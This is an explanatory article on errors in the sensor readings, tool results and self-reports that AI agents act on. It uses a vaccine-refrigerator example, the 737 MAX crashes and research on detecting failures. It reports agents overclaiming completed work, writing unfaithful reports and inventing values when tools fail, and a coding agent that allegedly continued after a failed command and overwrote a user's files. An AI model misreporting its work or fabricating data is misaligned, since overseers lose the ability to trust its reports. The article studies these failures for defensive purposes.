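# The reliability of tool results, sensor readings and self-reports that AI agents act on

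## What an agent acts on, and the ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by choosing an action, looking at the result, and then choosing the next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that learns from text and produces text. The software around the model turns some of its output into actions, such as querying a database, editing a file or sending a command to a machine. People use agents to repair software, operate websites, run office procedures and, in some cases, control robots.

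An agent knows about the world only through readings from measuring devices, replies from other programs, and its own earlier notes. Any of these can be wrong but look normal, and an agent that reasons correctly from wrong information can still do the wrong thing.

This section and later ones use an invented example in which an agent runs a pharmacy's vaccine refrigerator. The vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 °C, the range that NIST, the US measurement-standards institute, also gives for real vaccine refrigerators. The agent reads three temperature probes (A, B and C), a stock database and its own log. It can change the thermostat and later change it back. It can also order the stock destroyed, which costs $20,000 and which nobody can undo. If the agent makes a mistake, the pharmacy may throw away good vaccine or give patients spoiled vaccine.

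### The agent loop

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, breaks one turn of the loop into steps. The agent collects an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, and proposes an action. A validation step checks the proposal. The agent then executes the action, which changes the environment, and updates its memory for the next turn. In the pharmacy, probe A shows 8.6 °C at 03:00. The agent finds 5.2 °C in its log for 02:30 and proposes turning the thermostat down by one degree. The software confirms that the new setting is permitted. The agent sends the command, writes a log entry, and reads the probes again at 03:10.

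This kind of validation step can confirm that 4 °C is a permitted setting, but not that the refrigerator was actually at 8.6 °C. Xu does describe agents that vary their caution with the stakes, so that a harmless query goes ahead with little deliberation while a payment or a deletion triggers more evidence-gathering or a request for human approval. Destroying the stock likewise has higher stakes than changing the thermostat.

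Before acting, an agent has to estimate the condition of the world from its observations. Engineers call the actual condition the state and the agent's estimate the belief. The mathematical treatment goes back to Karl Johan Åström, who in 1965 described decision problems in which the decision-maker cannot observe the state directly. In that treatment, the belief is a set of probabilities that the agent revises with each observation.

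Suppose the agent starts with a 5% probability that the refrigerator is too warm, and probe A then shows a value above 8 °C. Suppose also that the probe shows such a value 90% of the time when the refrigerator really is too warm, and 2% of the time when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70.

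If the probe is worse than the agent assumed and gives false high readings 20% of the time instead of 2%, the probability that the refrigerator is too warm falls to about 0.19. The same reading can mean that the refrigerator is probably too warm or probably fine, depending on how often the probe is wrong, and the agent cannot learn that from the reading.

An agent built on a language model usually does no such calculation. Its working estimate is the text record of the task so far, which the software feeds back to the model at every step. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents in online commerce, defines the update as appending the latest action and its result to the history. A wrong result enters the history in the same way as a right one, and the agent bases later choices on it.

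### Readings, tool results and self-reports

A sensor reading is a value reported by a physical measuring device. It is evidence about the sensing element and its immediate surroundings. The pharmacist needs to know the temperature of the liquid in the vials, but the probe sits outside them. CDC's *Temperature Monitoring Equipment*, guidance for clinics from the US public-health agency, warns that a device near the walls, vent or door may read colder or warmer than the vaccine. The agency favours a buffered probe, which sits in glycol, glass beads or a similar material, because an unprotected thermometer reacts to the warm air that enters when someone opens the door. Even with a buffered probe, the recommended uncertainty is ±0.5 °C, so a display of 7.8 °C is compatible with vaccine at 8.3 °C, which is out of range.

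A tool result is what a program, database, search service, code executor or other agent returns when an agent calls it. If the stock database returns "40 doses, shelf 2", that is good evidence that someone once entered that record. It is weaker evidence that 40 doses are on shelf 2, since a pharmacist may have taken six this morning and not yet recorded it. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for an accurate tool output: the agent's input to the tool is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself works. An agent that asks about the wrong shelf can therefore be misled even when the database works correctly.

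In practice, sensor readings and tool results overlap. An agent normally gets a sensor's value by calling a program that fetches it, and that program can fail even when the sensor is working.

Reports from other agents count as tool results too, but more can go wrong before they arrive. If a second agent reads the delivery papers and sends the message "all stock arrived cold", that message depends on what the agent looked at, how it understood it and what it left out. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists among its failure categories agents attaching evidence to the wrong entity, misreading tool output and never sharing results with the agents that need them.

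A self-report is an agent's own statement about its confidence, its progress or the work it has done. It becomes an input when an agent reads its own notes back, as when it resumes a long job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the report is often the only account a later agent has of earlier work. A log entry such as "03:05, thermostat lowered to 4 °C" shows that the agent wrote those words, but not whether the command went out, the thermostat received it, or the refrigerator then cooled to 4 °C. Poor equipment may not hold the temperature it was set to. NIST describes a dormitory-style refrigerator that froze the vaccines inside when its set point drifted about 5 °C colder within two weeks.

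Self-reports are also checked against different evidence than tool results and sensor readings are. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes overclaims from hallucinations, the usual word for false statements by a language model. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent did not do according to the record of its tool calls, which it already has in front of it. A hallucination is instead judged against the input or general knowledge. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) applies the same approach as the overclaiming paper to agents that declare a software fault fixed, by comparing the declaration with the code. A statement such as "I am 95% sure the stock has spoiled" is also a self-report, but it is tested for calibration, which is how closely the agent's stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right.

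### Accuracy and ground truth

Judging whether any of these inputs is wrong requires comparing it with ground truth, which is the actual state of the world, or the correct answer, as established independently of the source being judged. Nobody ever has the exact ground truth for a temperature. The international vocabulary of measurement (JCGM, 2012) treats a true value as unknowable in practice and defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value.

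In the pharmacy, the reference would be a better thermometer with a certificate that links it to national standards through an unbroken chain of comparisons. A hand count of the vials would check the stock database, and a look at the dial would check the log entry about the thermostat. Each of these references can also be wrong, but they count as ground truth because they are much more trustworthy than the things they test and don't depend on them.

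Accuracy is closeness to the true value. JCGM distinguishes it from precision, which is the closeness of repeated measurements to one another. A probe that reads 6.0, 6.1 and 5.9 °C in a refrigerator at 5.0 °C is precise but inaccurate. When a source returns names or yes-or-no answers, accuracy is the share of its answers that match ground truth.

How much accuracy the agent needs depends on the decision. Sun and colleagues define a tool error that matters as an output far enough from the correct one to make the result of the task worse. An error of 0.4 °C is harmless when the refrigerator is at 5 °C, but at 7.8 °C it determines whether $20,000 of vaccine appears to be in range.

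### The kinds of error

| Error | What happens | In the refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings scatter unpredictably around the true value | At a steady 5.0 °C, probe A shows 4.8, then 5.3, then 4.9 |
| Bias | Readings miss by the same amount in the same direction | Probe B always shows 1 °C too little |
| Drift | The size of the miss changes over time | Probe C is 0.1 °C too high in January and 0.9 °C too high in June |
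| Stale value | The value was right earlier and no longer is | The agent receives 5.1 °C, measured before a power cut |
| Truncated data | Part of the answer is missing | The database returns 50 of 80 stock records |
| Right value for the wrong object | The value is a true fact about something else | 4.9 °C is the temperature of the refrigerator next door |
| Misread unit | The number is right and the scale is wrong | A probe sends 41 °F, which is 5 °C, and the agent takes it for 41 °C |
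| Invented value | No source produced the value | A query fails, and the agent writes "5.0 °C" in its log anyway |

Noise is the easiest of these to live with, because random errors tend to cancel when the agent averages many readings. Averaging does nothing for bias: a thousand readings from probe B have an average that is still 1 °C too low. Once someone has measured the bias, though, the agent can add the missing degree. Drift then spoils the correction, and this is why CDC wants the devices tested against a reference every two to three years, or on the manufacturer's schedule. (Metrologists call this calibration as well. It concerns an instrument, where the calibration of an agent's stated confidence concerns probabilities.)

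Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira (2017), in *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks*, describe other patterns seen in field sensors. A sensor may jam at one value, distort values outside a certain interval, or produce an occasional wild outlier. A sensor jammed at 5 °C would be particularly hard to notice here, because a steady 5 °C is what the pharmacist hopes to see.

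Most of the errors in the lower half of the table cannot be detected from the value alone. A reading of "5.1 °C" looks the same whether it is current or an hour old. Zhang and colleagues include outdated values in their classification of errors but leave them out of their benchmark, because an agent could recognise one only with earlier or dated evidence, which agents in the benchmark did not have. A truncated list can mislead an agent even if every item on it is correct. If the rabies vaccine is in record 63 and the agent sees only the first 50, it may conclude that the refrigerator holds none.

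### Explicit and silent failure

An explicit failure produces an error signal, such as an error message or a timeout. If the agent requests a reading from probe A and gets "no response", it has a sign that a value is missing. A silent failure is a well-formed but wrong result with no error signal. Zhang and colleagues count a result as a silent failure only if it differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, looks plausible, and fits the schema, the declared format of the tool's output. They class a malformed or plainly impossible value as an explicit failure, which seems right for a reading of 500 °C, provided some part of the system checks for it.

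The distinction matters because it affects how an agent can respond to a failure. According to Sun and colleagues, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out which source caused it, and choose a remedy. A good error message can take care of all three steps, but an agent may never notice a silent failure.

The same distinction applies to what the agent passes on. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that the next person or program can recover if the agent answers "the data is unavailable", but not if it makes up an answer.

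An explicit failure can also become silent as it passes through a system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from a personal-assistant system in continuous use. A logging bug saved the text of a web error page into a store of material for a language model. Given error text instead of news, the model invented an industry analysis about a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. All the automated tests passed. Something similar could happen with the refrigerator. If probe A times out, the program that collects the readings could fill the gap with the last good value to keep the chart continuous, and the agent would receive 5.1 °C.

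### Honest error and deliberate falsification

All of these errors can happen by accident, but people can also falsify inputs. An employee who left the door open overnight may edit the temperature record, or an intruder may send false readings over the network. Jesus and colleagues note that communication protocols usually detect and discard garbled messages, so an accidental wrong value becomes a missing one. A deliberately altered message may get through. Someone who falsifies data can also choose values that will pass the checks, and can make all three probes agree.

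An agent's self-report can be false without being a lie. *MCAIR* (2026) makes two yes-or-no judgments, and calls a final report unfaithful when it claims that the agent completed the task but the record of the agent's actions does not support that conclusion. The paper treats an unfaithful report as a mismatch between report and record, not as evidence of intentional deception. "Overclaim" likewise leaves the cause open. When the pharmacist finds a false log entry, the refrigerator is warm whatever caused the entry, but the cause will matter for preventing the next one.

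### Independence and provenance

Two sources have independent errors if learning that one is wrong gives no information about whether the other is. Suppose two probes are each wrong one time in 20. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once only one time in 400. If most of their errors have a common cause, such as a fault in a shared power supply, that figure can rise towards one in 20. An agent therefore learns little about reliability just by counting sources. If it copied "4.9 °C" from probe B into its log, the log entry adds no evidence for 4.9 °C beyond the probe's reading.

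To know that the entry was a copy, the agent needs its provenance, the record of where a value came from, when, and through what steps. A reading stored as "4.9 °C, probe B, middle shelf, measured 03:12, received directly from the probe" lets the agent catch a stale value, a wrong object or a misread unit, which a bare "4.9" does not. Wu counts missing provenance among the causes of fabricated output in the assistant system, where software inserted summaries from earlier days into the model's text without marking their origin. A value with a complete and correct record can still be wrong, for example if probe B reads 1 °C too low. A faulty program can also garble the record, or someone can forge it.

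## Tracing how a wrong input reaches an action

Provenance shows how a single value reached the agent. Someone who builds or judges an agent also needs to trace an action back to the values that can trigger it. If the vaccine agent reads three probes every ten minutes, it collects 432 readings a day, too many to check with equal care. A dependency trace shows which of them could lead to harm.

### Working back from the action

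The trace starts with a list of the actions that would do damage if the agent took them wrongly. Destroying the vaccine stock comes first because nobody can undo it. The list also includes changing the thermostat, because a setting that is much too low may freeze the vaccine before the agent reverses it. Doing nothing belongs on the list too, because patients may get spoiled vaccine if a jammed probe shows 5 °C while the refrigerator warms up.

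For each action, the builder writes down the exact condition under which the agent takes it, then traces every value in that condition back to a sensor, a document or a person. Suppose the agent orders the stock destroyed once probe A has shown more than 8 °C for longer than the product's time limit, here four hours. At least five values feed into that order, although the rule seems to depend on one temperature.

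For each value, the builder assumes that only that value is wrong. If the order would still go out, the builder marks the value.

| Value | Where the agent gets it | A possible error | Can this error alone trigger the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Probe A | The probe has drifted and shows 8.4 °C all night, when the true value is 7.5 °C | Yes |
| Start of the warm period | The agent's log | The log has 23:00 instead of 02:00 | Yes, during a short warm period |
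| Time limit | Product guidance, through a search tool | The search returns the one-hour limit of another vaccine | Yes, during a short warm period |
| Location of probe A | Equipment list | Someone has moved the probe to the refrigerator next door | Yes, if that one is warm |
| Contents of the refrigerator | Stock database | The database lists doses that are stored elsewhere | No, but a justified order would destroy the wrong doses |

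If the pharmacist asked to approve the order sees only the agent's summary, "above 8 °C since 23:00, limit four hours", her approval depends on the same probe and log entry as the order itself. Her approval is an independent check only if she also looks at another source, such as a separate thermometer.

The builder can deal with a marked value by requiring a second value that is unlikely to share its faults. Or the builder can make the action less drastic. The agent could have the stock locked away with a "do not use" label and leave destroying it to someone who has measured the temperature. If the reading was false, the pharmacy would then go a morning without vaccine instead of losing $20,000.

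Engineers have formal versions of this procedure. A fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from each component and works forward to the effects of its failure. The rules required neither analysis for the part of the Boeing 737 MAX that was involved in two crashes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

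On each of two flights that crashed, an automatic function pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a false value from one sensor. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 181 passengers and eight crew, according to World of Aviation (2019). Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, according to the Ethiopian news agency ENA (2022), which brings the total to 346.

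Engineers had written the function as a fixed control rule, with no language model and no learning from data. The case is relevant to AI agents because investigators documented the whole path from a false value to an action.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, explains that Boeing added it after new engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle was high in manual flight with the wing flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft had two flight control computers and an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight, and it used only the sensor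 on its own side.

The false value came from a replacement sensor. KNKT concludes that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated it in 2017. An engineer fitted it to the left side of the aircraft the day before the crash. Boeing later ran the installation test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, which failed the test, so a proper test should have caught the fault. The engineer said the test had gone well, but he had not recorded the values, and the photographs he offered as evidence showed a different aircraft.

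On the accident flight, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right. As the nose lifted off the runway, the false value set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The speed and altitude displays on the two sides also showed different values. When the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic system, MCAS, moved the stabilizer towards nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain countered it with the electric trim switches on his control column. This reset MCAS, which could then act again after five seconds.

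MCAS activated more than twenty times in about nine minutes, and for most of that time the captain kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to cancel the effect of MCAS. Near the end, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute and the control column required over 100 pounds of force.

During the flight, the first officer wanted a second source for the aircraft's altitude, so he asked the air traffic controller and heard "900 feet". But KNKT points out that the controller's radar display gets the altitude from the aircraft's own transmission, so the answer added no independent evidence.

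Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation as "Major", a category below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic". Only those two categories required a fault tree and a failure modes analysis. KNKT believes that the failure modes analysis could have exposed the dependence on one sensor. Boeing based the lower classification on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds. On the previous day's flight, with the same faulty sensor, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution.

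During development, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6° to 2.5°, out of a physical maximum of 4.2° nose-down. Two uncorrected activations could then reach that maximum. Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment but did not update the stabilizer safety document. An analysis that traces an agent's inputs could go out of date in the same way if the agent's owner later gives it wider permissions.

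A low sensor failure rate did not make MCAS safe, because a single false angle-of-attack value could activate it. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s in more than 240 million flight hours over 17 years, or about one every ten million hours. Most came from angle-of-attack failures. In its analysis of the air data system, Boeing considered the loss of one sensor followed by a false value from the other, but it treated these failures as independent and judged the combination extremely improbable.

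EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian report, attributes the crash to an erroneous angle-of-attack input from a single source. It traces that input into the air data system, the autothrottle, the flight controls and the flight director. The aircraft made four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded, and hit the ground six minutes after take-off. Flightradar24 notes that the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS activation as the probable cause, and that the US and French authorities took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. For the Lion Air crash, KNKT gave a wider list of nine contributing factors, including maintenance, training and the crew's handling of the emergency.

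The second crash led to a 20-month worldwide grounding. Boeing told KNKT that the revised system compares both sensors, and that if they differ by 5.5° or more, MCAS does not activate and an indicator alerts the pilots. MCAS also gives only one input each time the angle of attack is high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than the crew can counteract. These changes removed MCAS's dependence on a single sensor and limited how far it could move the stabilizer.

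When two sensors disagree, their readings alone do not show which one is right, but MCAS can stay off. The vaccine agent has no such safe default, because the vaccine may really be warm. It needs a way to settle the disagreement, which a later section covers.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager posting as anuraag2601, reported in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* that Google's command-line coding agent had lost his data. According to Slashdot, he had asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder, and afterwards could not find the folder. According to AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry, the command to create the folder had failed, but the agent allegedly carried on as if the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote all but one file.

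The overwriting is consistent with how a move command can work. If the destination folder doesn't exist, the system may treat the destination as a new name for the file. Each later file then takes the same name and replaces the previous one, until only the last file is left.

Every move therefore depended on the folder being there, and checking the directory before the first move would probably have saved the files. The moves were destructive only because an earlier step had failed. Since moving a file seems harmless, a builder might well leave it off the list of consequential actions.

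The evidence for this case is much weaker than for the crashes. It rests on Gupta's account, and part of the explanation is a self-report by the agent, which told him that the folder command had "likely failed silently". The word "likely" suggests that the agent was guessing. One reader in the forum thread *Another AI fail* objected that the agent's explanation of where the files went made no sense. If the folder command did return an error message, the agent overlooked an explicit failure, which would be worse than being misled by a silent one.

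### How errors add up over a long task

In these cases one false belief was enough. A long task gives an agent many chances to pick one up. Suppose an agent receives 20 results, each wrong with probability 2%, and catches a share d of the wrong ones. The probability that a given result is wrong and gets past the agent is 0.02(1 − d). If the results are independent, the probability that this never happens in 20 results is (1 − 0.02(1 − d))^20, so the chance of at least one uncaught error is

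1 − (1 − 0.02(1 − d))^20.

| Share of errors caught (d) | 20 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 18% |

An agent that catches 90% of errors over 100 results is about as likely to miss at least one as an agent that catches half of them over 20. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 results, an agent would have to catch more than 97% of errors. A later section covers how many errors current agents catch.

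Errors are often not independent. Suppose all 20 results come from probe A, and a calibration fault makes either all of them wrong or none. The chance of at least one error is then 2%, instead of 33% with independent errors, but the average number of wrong results is still 0.4 per task. The wrong readings also agree with each other, which makes the fault harder to notice.

Errors can also cause further errors. An agent that reads the wrong shelf number will query the wrong shelf next. This makes more of the later results wrong, but it does not raise the chance of at least one error, since the first has already happened.

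The detection rate d also varies with the type of error. An agent may notice nearly every empty result but almost no wrong numbers that look plausible. If all the errors in a task are plausible and the agent catches only 10% of them, the chance of at least one uncaught error over 20 results is about 30%, however high its average detection rate is on other tasks.

Many uncaught errors do no harm. If the agent misreads the temperature as 5.4 °C instead of 5.1 °C, it will do the same thing. Suppose a quarter of the uncaught errors would change the outcome. With d = 0, the chance of a changed outcome over 20 results is then 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.25)^20, or about 10%. The dependency trace shows which results would change the outcome if they were wrong.

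### What agents do with wrong results and right ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, an ICML 2026 study, measured how often one wrong tool result spoils an agent's answer. It used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers started from runs in which the agent had answered correctly, corrupted one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue from there with working tools. They did this in 3,175 runs, with three models and six kinds of corruption.

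The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged, but in 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The model mattered most. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when it was fluent but wrong.

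If 12.5% of wrong results lead to a wrong answer, the formula gives about 5% over 20 results instead of 33%. That is probably too low for many tasks, because the agents in the study could look up the same facts again, and the models may have known some of them from their training data. No model can know the temperature of a particular refrigerator from its training data. But GPT-4.1 is from 2025 and Llama-3.3 is from 2024, and newer models may recover more often.

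An agent can also go wrong after its tool has produced the right value. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions to answer with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. The program writes its results to a report, and an agent can also ask it to write selected values to a second file with more digits. In one condition the agent saw the report directly, while in another it got a table of contents and had to open the parts it wanted.

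With the table of contents, three GPT models skipped the report in 42 to 60% of runs and mostly answered from the file they had defined themselves. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated its value instead of rounding it to 2.751, and chose 2.750. When truncation led to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

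Because PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations and see where each answer had gone wrong. On numerical questions, GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about equally often with the report in view and with the table of contents (65% and 62.5% of runs). But when it had seen the correct value, it answered correctly 95% of the time with the report and 82% with the table of contents.

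The researchers then stopped GPT-5.2 just after its first successful simulation and continued from the same point in both conditions. Its accuracy was 71.2% with the report in view and 61.8% with the table of contents. Since the simulation was identical, the 9.4-percentage-point drop must come from how the agent received the result.

Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. When the instructions named the report as the authoritative file, the agents almost always opened it, and they answered correctly about 99% of the time when they saw the right value. So the main problem was which file they read. The effect is probably smaller in most other work, since the answer options here often differed only in the last digit. For the vaccine agent, losing a digit matters near the 8 °C limit, where 8.04 °C can become 8.0 °C.

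The compounding formula does not cover this kind of failure, because no tool result was wrong. A dependency trace has to extend to the copy the agent reads just before it acts. In the refrigerator case, that copy could be a rounded value in the agent's notes rather than the probe's reading.

### When later evidence corrects an early error

An agent can correct an error by checking the same thing again before it acts, provided the original fault doesn't affect the second check. If probe A shows 8.6 °C at 03:00 because of a brief electrical disturbance, the 03:10 reading will probably be correct. If the probe has drifted, the next reading will be wrong too, and only another thermometer can reveal the error.

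A wrong conclusion is much harder to correct when later readings cannot contradict it. If an agent wrongly concludes that "the refrigerator is at 8.6 °C", the next accurate reading will contradict it. But if the agent writes "stock spoiled overnight" in its log, normal readings in the morning will not contradict the note, because spoiled vaccine stays spoiled when it cools down again. If the agent resumes work from this note at 08:00, it may destroy the stock without ever checking the reading that led to it.

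A hand-over can also remove the evidence that would have corrected an error. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the captain compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. The crew later switched off the electric stabilizer trim, which stopped the nose-down movements. When they switched it on again, the aircraft pitched down, so they switched it off and left it off for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. By then they knew that the stabilizer was moving by itself and how to stop it.

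KNKT found that very little of this reached the next crew. The captain logged the disagreeing speed and altitude displays and a warning light. He did not log the stabilizer movements, the switches that had stopped them, or the stick shaker, which he thought the speed problem had caused. The crew also returned the switches to their normal position after landing. The engineer in Jakarta therefore treated the problem as a fault in the air-pressure lines, flushed them, ran a test and released the aircraft. The cockpit recording of the next crew's preparation contains no discussion of the earlier problems.

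Something similar happened during the accident flight. The captain had been trimming against MCAS for minutes, but when he handed over control he did not tell the first officer how much trimming the aircraft needed. KNKT thinks this may have contributed to the first officer's inability to cope.

An agent that corrects an error without recording it leaves the same kind of gap. Suppose the vaccine agent takes a false 8.6 °C from probe A, later gets 5.2 °C from probe B, and carries on with the right value. If it does not record that probe A was wrong, the false reading stays in the log, and the next agent to read the log may use it. To fix this, the agent can mark the reading as wrong and then trace every conclusion and planned action that used it. The tracing is possible only if the agent recorded which reading each conclusion came from.

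## Measuring how often a source is wrong

The formula for how errors add up over a long task used an assumed error rate of 2%. Finding a real source's error rate requires checking its answers against ground truth.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose the pharmacist picks 300 of the stock database's answers at random over three months, counts the vials herself each time, and finds 12 answers wrong. Her estimate of the error rate is 4%, though with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%. If she had checked only the answers that looked odd, her estimate would probably have been too high.

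The average error rate may not describe any particular answer well. Suppose 240 of the answers were about stock that nobody had moved that day, and 2 of those were wrong (0.8%). The other 60 were about stock that someone had moved, and 10 of those were wrong (17%). The agent can then use the database for stock that hasn't been moved and ask for a hand count of stock that has. To split the answers this way, the pharmacist has to record not only whether each answer was right but also the kind of query, the age of the value, the software version and the conditions at the time.

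Real temperature loggers vary in a similar way. *Calibration Stability of Data Loggers Used for Vaccine Temperature Monitoring* (Chojnacky, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports 573 comparisons of 40 loggers, of eight models, with reference temperatures. The loggers were within their stated accuracy 96% of the time. But one model failed 9 of 16 comparisons at 25 °C, always by reading too high. Its manufacturer had calibrated it only at 5.6 °C. This error hardly matters for a vaccine refrigerator, where 25 °C is already far too warm, but it would matter for medicines that a pharmacy keeps at room temperature.

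The test can also produce false failures. Another model failed 6 of 18 comparisons at 5 °C by reading too low. Its probe sat in about 31 ml of fluid, several times more than in the other models, and the researchers had sometimes allowed less than three hours at that temperature, so the probe was probably still warming up. It had no failures in the last trial, when the researchers waited longer.

A source that gives yes-or-no verdicts needs two error rates, one for how often it accepts something invalid and one for how often it rejects something valid. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of how to build systems around unreliable language models, uses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for stacking blocks. GPT-4's verdicts were right 61% of the time, but it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans (84%) and rejected only 1 of 55 valid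 ones. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 59% were valid, compared with 55% of all the plans, so its approval was almost no evidence that a plan was valid. GPT-4 is far behind current models, but both error rates need to be measured for any judge.

Samani and Atkeson also advise recording each answer before another component changes it. In the same experiment, 40 of GPT-4's 100 first plans were valid, and 88 were valid after a checking program sent the invalid ones back for revision. The 88% describes the whole system and would be badly misleading as an estimate for GPT-4 alone.

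### Uptime

Uptime is the share of time in which a tool responds. It is easy to measure, because a monitoring program only has to send requests and count the replies. If a stock database answers 43,196 of 43,200 requests in a month, its uptime is 99.99%. The figure would be the same if every record in the database were a month out of date, because uptime does not measure whether the replies are correct.

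Instruments can also keep running while giving wrong readings. When Chojnacky and colleagues cooled a chamber to about −50 °C, below the rated range of several loggers, two of them showed +53 °C. Two others showed −40 °C, the lowest value in their range, which is worse because it looks plausible for a freezer. Another logger stuck at 1.3 °C in a bath of melting ice until someone reset it.

A valid format is also weak evidence that a tool's results are correct. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the public registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 48.8% started and completed the opening exchange of messages. Those servers offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a serious fault in its declared format. But Afsar did not test whether the tools gave right answers, so the study gives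 no error rate.

The study shows why the sample should be random. Of 24 servers that Afsar picked by hand, mainly well-known ones, 66.7% started. With so few servers, the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%, so the size of the gap between them and the random sample is uncertain. The hand-picked servers started more often, as one would expect if people tend to pick tools they have already seen working.

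### When the checks find no errors

A source that passes every check may still have a substantial error rate. If the source is wrong with probability p and the checks are independent, the chance that n checks all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n checks without an error, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for complications that they had not yet seen, provided n is above 30.

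After 300 checks with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks with no errors. A single error in 300 checks raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Afsar used the same reasoning for the labels that indicate to an agent whether a tool is safe to call. On each of 194 servers, either all of the tools were labelled or none were, which puts the 95% upper bound on the share of partly labelled servers at 1.5%. An earlier run had found 4 such servers among 214, or 1.9%, and Afsar reports the disagreement without explaining it. The bound may be wrong, as 95% bounds sometimes are, and the registry may also have changed between the runs.

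The rule fails badly when the checks are not independent. Probe A takes a reading every ten minutes, so it produces 300 readings in about two days. If someone compares all of them with a good thermometer and finds no errors, they learn that the probe worked for those two days, but much less about whether it will work next month.

### What a single alarm means

Once someone has measured a probe's error rates, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real, as in the earlier example with probe A. Suppose that the refrigerator is really too warm at 1% of readings. Probe A alarms in 95% of those cases, and also in 2% of the cases when the refrigerator is fine. In 10,000 readings, about ten weeks' worth, the expected counts are:

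| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator too warm | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Refrigerator fine | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are real, or about 32%. False alarms outnumber real ones because the refrigerator is fine much more often than it is too warm. There are almost three false alarms a day, enough that the staff will learn to ignore the probe. Readings without an alarm are much more trustworthy, since only 5 in 9,707 are wrong.

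How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common overheating is. If the power has just been off and the chance of overheating is 10%, an alarm is right 84% of the time. If overheating occurs at only 0.1% of readings, the same alarm is right less than 5% of the time. To judge an alarm, an agent therefore needs both the probe's error rates and a record of how often the refrigerator has really been too warm.

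An agent that puts the rule-of-three bound into this calculation as a precaution can end up trusting alarms too little. Suppose the probe has given no false alarms in 150 checks, so the bound is 2%. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, an alarm is right 91% of the time, but an agent using the bound would believe it is right only 32% of the time. It might then ignore an alarm that is very probably real. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later calculations, and recommends working with the full range of plausible values instead.

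### When the estimate no longer applies

Samani and Atkeson stress that an estimate holds only for the model, the machine and the kinds of input that produced it. One system in their review searches for good experimental settings and asks a language model for suggestions only when the search has stalled. Its evidence about the model therefore comes only from stalled searches and may not apply when a search is progressing.

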